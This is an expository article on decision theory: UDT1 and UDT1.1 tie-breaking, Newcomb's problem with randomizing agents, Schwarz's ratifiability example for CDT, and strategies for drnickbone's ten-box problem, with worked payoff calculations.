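UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy and breaks ties in a shared way. In a later forum discussion, one contributor argued that only the choice of a whole policy is essential to the theory, since every decision theory needs some way to break ties. Even if A-first had a slightly higher payoff than B-first, so that there was no tie, UDT1 would still have trouble, because copy 1 has no obvious way to prove that choosing A would lead to any particular payoff.

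The same contributor gave an example with no tie. An experimenter tells each of two people in separate rooms which of two buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. A UDT1 agent told to press button 1 can't work out the payoff if everyone with that instruction obeys, because it may also depend on what someone told to press button 2 would do. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies and finds that obeying always earns $500. Always pressing button 1 would average $175 if the four combinations of instructions were equally likely.

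Another commenter argued that Dai didn't need a new theory for his example. UDT1 doesn't specify how an agent judges what its outputs imply, so one could build a UDT1 agent whose judgments lead copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B. Someone replied that this was cheating, because the builder would have chosen the strategies in advance and called them intuition. The commenter had shown that a successful UDT1 agent can exist, but Dai wanted a procedure to find the right policy without the builder's help.

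*UDT1.01*, the first post in a later series on making UDT computable, compares a UDT1 agent to a player in a game with its other selves. They share the same goal but can still end up in a poor Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two copies each get $200 if both press button 2, $100 if both press button 1, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to press button 1, neither gains by switching. An agent that chooses one policy for all its selves avoids this equilibrium.

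It also requires far more computation. An agent that acts over ten steps, with two possible observations and two possible acts at each, may have to act after any of 1,023 histories. It therefore has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. *UDT1.01* adds that no shortcut works in general, because an environment could reward one arbitrary policy and punish every other.

Dai said that his remedy was straightforward only if all the agents had the same code and preferences. Commenters tested this by changing the labels. Given the numbers 1 and 2 and the letters A and B, most people would think of pairing 1 with A. But if Omega labels one agent with a spade and the other with a club, the agents may order the suits differently. One commenter would have used alphabetical order, and another cited the ranking of suits in bridge, which puts spades above clubs. If one agent uses alphabetical order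 and the other uses the bridge ranking, they adopt opposite policies and get nothing, though either order would work if both used it.

Dai replied that people could obviously find a way to win such games. He wanted to know whether an agent could win by considering only the logical connections between its own choice and the other player's. The two tied policies suggest that it can't, because those connections favor neither policy.

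### Agents that toss coins in Newcomb's problem

The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't cover agents that choose at random. Suppose the Predictor knows the probability x that the agent will one-box but can't foresee which choice the agent will make. It makes the forecast that is more likely to be right, so it fills box B if x is above one half and leaves it empty if x is below. If x is one half, the two forecasts are equally likely to be right, and the Predictor has a tie.

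If the Predictor fills the box when there is a tie, an agent whose x is at least one half gets an average of

$1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − x).

The average payoff is greatest when x is one half. A TDT agent should therefore toss a fair coin, which earns $1,000,500 on average, $500 more than one-boxing with certainty.

If the Predictor leaves the box empty when there is a tie, the same coin toss earns only $500 on average. An agent that one-boxes 50.1% of the time averages $1,000,499, and one that does so 50.01% of the time averages $1,000,499.90. The agent can always earn slightly more by moving closer to 50%, but it loses the million at exactly 50%. No policy is optimal, so "choose the best option" again gives no answer. The agent loses very little money as a result, since one-boxing 50.001% of the time averages only a cent less than the unattainable $1,000,500.

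The two conventions differ by a million dollars for an agent at exactly one half, but a slightly imprecise Predictor makes them equivalent. Suppose its estimate of x has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimate is then almost never exactly one half, so the rule for that case doesn't matter. An agent that tosses a fair coin finds box B full only half the time and averages $500,500. The best policy is to one-box about 54.6% of the time, which leaves a safety margin and earns about $1,000,452. With this noise, an optimal policy also exists under the convention that otherwise has none.

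Other conventions don't reward coin tossing. In a forum discussion of a brain that is sensitive to quantum noise, a commenter suggested that the Predictor should put an amount in box B proportional to the agent's chance of one-boxing. An agent that tosses a fair coin would then find $500,000 in the box. An agent that one-boxes with probability x would win $1,000 + $999,000x on average, so it should one-box for certain. The average is the same if the Predictor foresees how the coin will land and fills the box only if the agent will one-box.

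Nozick's Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to randomize consciously. His examples include letting the choice depend on whether the next object you see is blue. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* credits this rule to Newcomb himself. The four conventions agree about agents that don't randomize:

| When the Predictor fills box B | Two-box | Toss a fair coin | One-box | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
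| Chance of one-boxing is at least one half | $1,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,000 | Toss a fair coin |
| Chance of one-boxing is more than one half | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 | None |
| In proportion to the chance of one-boxing | $1,000 | $500,500 | $1,000,000 | One-box |
| Never for agents that randomize | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 | One-box |

A record of past games may not show which convention applies. In Arbital's example, Omega has predicted 67 choices without a mistake. If ten of those people had decided by tossing a fair coin and Omega couldn't foresee the tosses, the chance of a perfect record would be less than one in 1,000. Either Omega can foresee the tosses, or few of the 67 people tossed coins and the record is little evidence of how Omega treats those who do.

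If box A holds $1,000,000, the proportional rule gives every agent an average of exactly $1,000,000, whatever the probability x is. The tie between one-boxing and two-boxing therefore becomes a tie between all possible values of x.

When box A holds $1,000, a CDT agent takes both boxes under all four conventions, because it calculates that tossing a coin would lose it $500 on average. If box A is empty, the agent faces a tie. Schwarz builds an example on this tie in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, where the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent may also toss a fair coin. The predictor foresees the decision to toss but not the result, and agents that toss find the $100 half the time.

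Before the agent sees inside the opaque box, it must bet on whether the predictor correctly forecast how many boxes it would take. Betting that the forecast was correct wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. Betting that it was incorrect wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it wasn't. Schwarz considers a version of CDT that permits only ratifiable acts. If several acts are ratifiable, the agent picks the one with the highest expected value given that it is chosen. Making one decision at a time, this agent one-boxes, bets that the forecast was correct, and ends up with $125.

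The same agent does worse if it has to choose a complete plan at the start. An agent certain that it will one-box and bet on a correct forecast is also certain that the $100 is there. It calculates that taking both boxes and betting on an incorrect forecast would earn $175, so its $125 plan isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet on an incorrect forecast, which earns $75 on average. Schwarz concludes that the extra control makes the predictor likely to have given the agent worse options.

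Even the coin-tossing plan is ratifiable only because of a tie. An agent certain that it will toss the coin also values one-boxing and two-boxing at $75 each, if it combines them with the same bet. If its settled disposition were to two-box in this tie, the predictor would foresee that, and the agent would lose $25. A UDT agent has neither problem, because it lets the forecast vary with the plan and finds the $125 plan best. Choosing a whole policy let Dai's copies succeed where they had failed, but it helps only if the agent also counts its policy's effect on the forecast.

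### Favorite numbers

drnickbone's follow-up post and the comments under it look for a way around the 10% limit in the ten-box problem. As *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes it, the Predictor fills the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take and breaks ties in favor of the lowest number. The 10% limit assumes that the simulated and real agents take each box with the same probability. Two TDT agents with different code can avoid this by letting their choices depend on the code.

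In drnickbone's first proposal, the Predictor simulates one particular TDT program many times and reveals nothing about that program's code. Every TDT program calculates a favorite number, 1 or 2, from its own code. drnickbone suggests using SHA-256, a standard hash function that always converts the same text to the same random-looking number. The program's favorite number is the first binary digit of the result plus one. Half of all programs should favor box 1 and half box 2.

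Each agent always takes its favorite box. If the simulated program's favorite is box 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability, so the money goes in box 2. If its favorite is box 2, the money goes in box 1. The real agent wins if its favorite differs from the simulated program's, which happens half the time. An outsider knows only that the money is in box 1 or box 2, so it also wins half the time.

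This strategy keeps a tie and uses the Predictor's rule for breaking it. If the Predictor instead chose at random among the nine tied boxes, an agent with a favorite of 1 or 2 would win about 5.6% of the time, less often than if it picked a box uniformly at random. An outsider would take one of boxes 3 to 10 and win 11.1% of the time.

The strategy also fails if the Predictor simulates many randomly chosen TDT programs and combines their choices. Half would take box 1 and half box 2, so the money would be in box 3, which no TDT agent would take. drnickbone concluded that in this version TDT agents can only go back to picking uniformly and winning 10% of the time.

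Suppose next that the Predictor reveals the simulated program's code, including to the simulated program itself. A program that recognizes the code as its own should pick uniformly, and it still wins only 10% of the time. Any other TDT program can work this out, so it takes box 1 and always wins. This strategy is the ten-box version of proving that you are not the simulation.

A commenter suggested a different reading of the rules, in which the Predictor draws two TDT programs, S and T, at random. It shows T's code to S and calculates how likely S is to take each box. It then fills a box according to those probabilities and shows S's code to the real agent. drnickbone objected that a truthful Predictor couldn't say it had given S "this problem" if S saw different code. The commenter thought the problem included the random draw, so S and the real agent did face the same problem.

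For this version the commenter amended the favorite-number strategy:

- If the displayed program has a different favorite from yours, take your own favorite.
- If it has the same favorite, take that box with probability 1/10 + δ, where δ is a very small number, and take the other nine equally often.

We can check the result by working out where the money goes. If S and T have different favorites, S takes its own favorite for certain. If they have the same favorite, S is slightly more likely to take that box than any other. Either way, the other nine boxes tie for least likely, so the money goes in box 2 if S's favorite is box 1, and in box 1 if S's favorite is box 2.

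The real agent has a different favorite from S half the time, and then it always wins. Otherwise it wins just under 10% of the time. Its overall chance is therefore 50% + 5%, or about 55%, as the commenter claimed. Without the small δ, a program whose favorite is 1 would pick uniformly whenever T had the same favorite, and the money would be in box 1 instead of box 2. The overall chance would then fall to 42.5%.

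### Unlucky numbers

drnickbone improved on this by having each program calculate an *unlucky* number from 1 to 10, the number of the box it will always be least likely to take. The Predictor then puts the money in S's unlucky box. Anyone who sees S's code can calculate which box that is.

In the version with one fixed T, the real agent follows these rules:

| Box | If S's unlucky number differs from yours | If S's unlucky number is the same as yours |
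|---|---|---|
| S's unlucky number | 1 − δ | 1/10 − δ |
| Your own unlucky number | 0 | (the same box) |
| Each other box | δ/8 | 1/10 + δ/9 |

S follows the same rules when it sees T's code. If their unlucky numbers differ, S never takes its own unlucky box and takes every other box with positive probability. If their numbers are the same, S takes the unlucky box slightly less often than any other box. S's unlucky box is therefore its single least likely choice in both cases, so the Predictor has no tie to break.

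The real agent's unlucky number differs from S's nine times in ten, so its chance of winning is

0.9(1 − δ) + 0.1(0.1 − δ) = 0.91 − δ.

This confirms drnickbone's figure of about 91%. If δ is 1%, the agent wins 90% of the time.

drnickbone asked whether a better strategy existed. If the money's position depends only on S's code, none does. An agent that would put the money in the same box as S must itself be least likely to take that box, so it wins at most 10% of the time in such a pairing. With ten boxes, at least a tenth of all pairings are of this kind. The best possible average is therefore 90% + 1%, which the unlucky-number strategy approaches as δ shrinks.

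TDT agents do even better if the Predictor shows S many different programs in turn and averages its choices. The real agent still sees S's code. It can now use simpler rules:

- If S's unlucky number differs from yours, take S's unlucky box.
- If it is the same as yours, take that box with probability 1 − δ and divide the remaining δ equally among the other nine.

Suppose that S's unlucky number is 7. One program in ten that S sees also has the unlucky number 7, and S then takes box 7 with probability 1 − δ. The other programs lead S to take their own unlucky boxes. On average, S takes box 7 with probability (1 − δ)/10 and each other box with probability 1/10 + δ/90. Box 7 is the least likely choice, so it holds the money. The real agent takes box 7 for certain nine times in ten and with probability 1 − δ otherwise, so its overall chance of winning is

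1 − δ/10.

At a δ of 1%, the agent wins 99.9% of the time. This strategy beats the 91% strategy because S can often take its own unlucky box when it sees a matching program, as long as it takes that box slightly less often than the others on average. If the Predictor looked at S's response to only one T, these rules would create ties again, and the agent would win only about 10% of the time. An agent therefore needs to know whose code the Predictor has simulated and how it uses those simulations.

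The unlucky-number strategies usually lose at δ = 0. With the averaging Predictor, S takes all ten boxes equally often, so the money goes in box 1. The real agent still takes S's unlucky box, which is box 1 only a tenth of the time. Its chance of winning therefore falls from almost 100% at any tiny positive δ to 10% at zero. With one fixed T, the chance falls from 91% to about 11%.

A positive δ must still be large enough for the Predictor to notice. A commenter estimated that this would take on the order of 1/δ simulations. If the programs that S sees are random, the number must grow more like 1/δ², because quadrupling the number of simulations only halves the sampling error. With a billion simulations, a δ of 0.001 is more than enough. It makes S's unlucky box about 0.011 percentage points less likely than the others, roughly eight times the usual difference due to chance, and costs the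 real agent $100 on average.

### When outsiders can find the same box

The unlucky-number strategies raise the TDT agent's winnings without reducing the outsider's, because an outsider who sees S's code can calculate S's unlucky number and take the right box every time. In the original problem, the outsider wins $900,000 more than the TDT agent. The difference falls to about $90,000 in the version with one fixed T, and to about $100 in the averaging version if δ is 0.001.

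An outsider that couldn't run S's code could fail to find the money. It would know only that the money was equally likely to be in any of the ten boxes, so it would win 10% of the time. The TDT agent would win 91% of the time in the version with one fixed T, so the outsider would be at a disadvantage.

If the Predictor pools many TDT programs and reveals none of their code, TDT agents can't use a strict minimum to win more often. They may be able to work out which box they collectively take least often, but if they all took that box, it would no longer be the least likely. They can still hide from outsiders which box it is. drnickbone suggested that the most powerful TDT agents could decide which box to take less often by using a "logical coin", a calculation too hard for anyone except themselves and the Predictor, while the other TDT agents pick uniformly.

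Suppose 1% of the TDT agents in the pool can do the calculation and never take the chosen box. The money goes in that box. An outsider who detects no difference between the boxes takes box 1 and wins 10% of the time, assuming the calculation is equally likely to pick any box. TDT agents win 9.9% of the time on average, because the 1% who avoid the box never win.

The hidden box costs TDT agents an average of $1,000 each and costs an outsider $900,000. By comparison, two-boxing to reduce rivals' winnings in drnickbone's other problem costs a TDT agent $999,000 and an outsider $1,000,000. With the logical coin, a TDT agent should favor the plan if it values each dollar an outsider loses at more than about a ninth of a cent, even if there is only one outsider per TDT agent. The plan fails against an outsider who can also do the hard calculation, because that outsider wins every time.

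Another commenter suggested that a TDT agent could simulate a particular CDT rival before deciding. For example, it could then choose the rival's box slightly more often than the others. The money would never be in that box, so the rival would never get it. If the TDT agent lowered its probability of choosing each other box by one in a million, the plan would cost it an average of $1. The commenter thought the CDT agent couldn't avoid this, because it couldn't identify its own decision inside the TDT agent's calculation. If the rival could also simulate the TDT agent, each program would have to finish simulating the other before it could choose a box.
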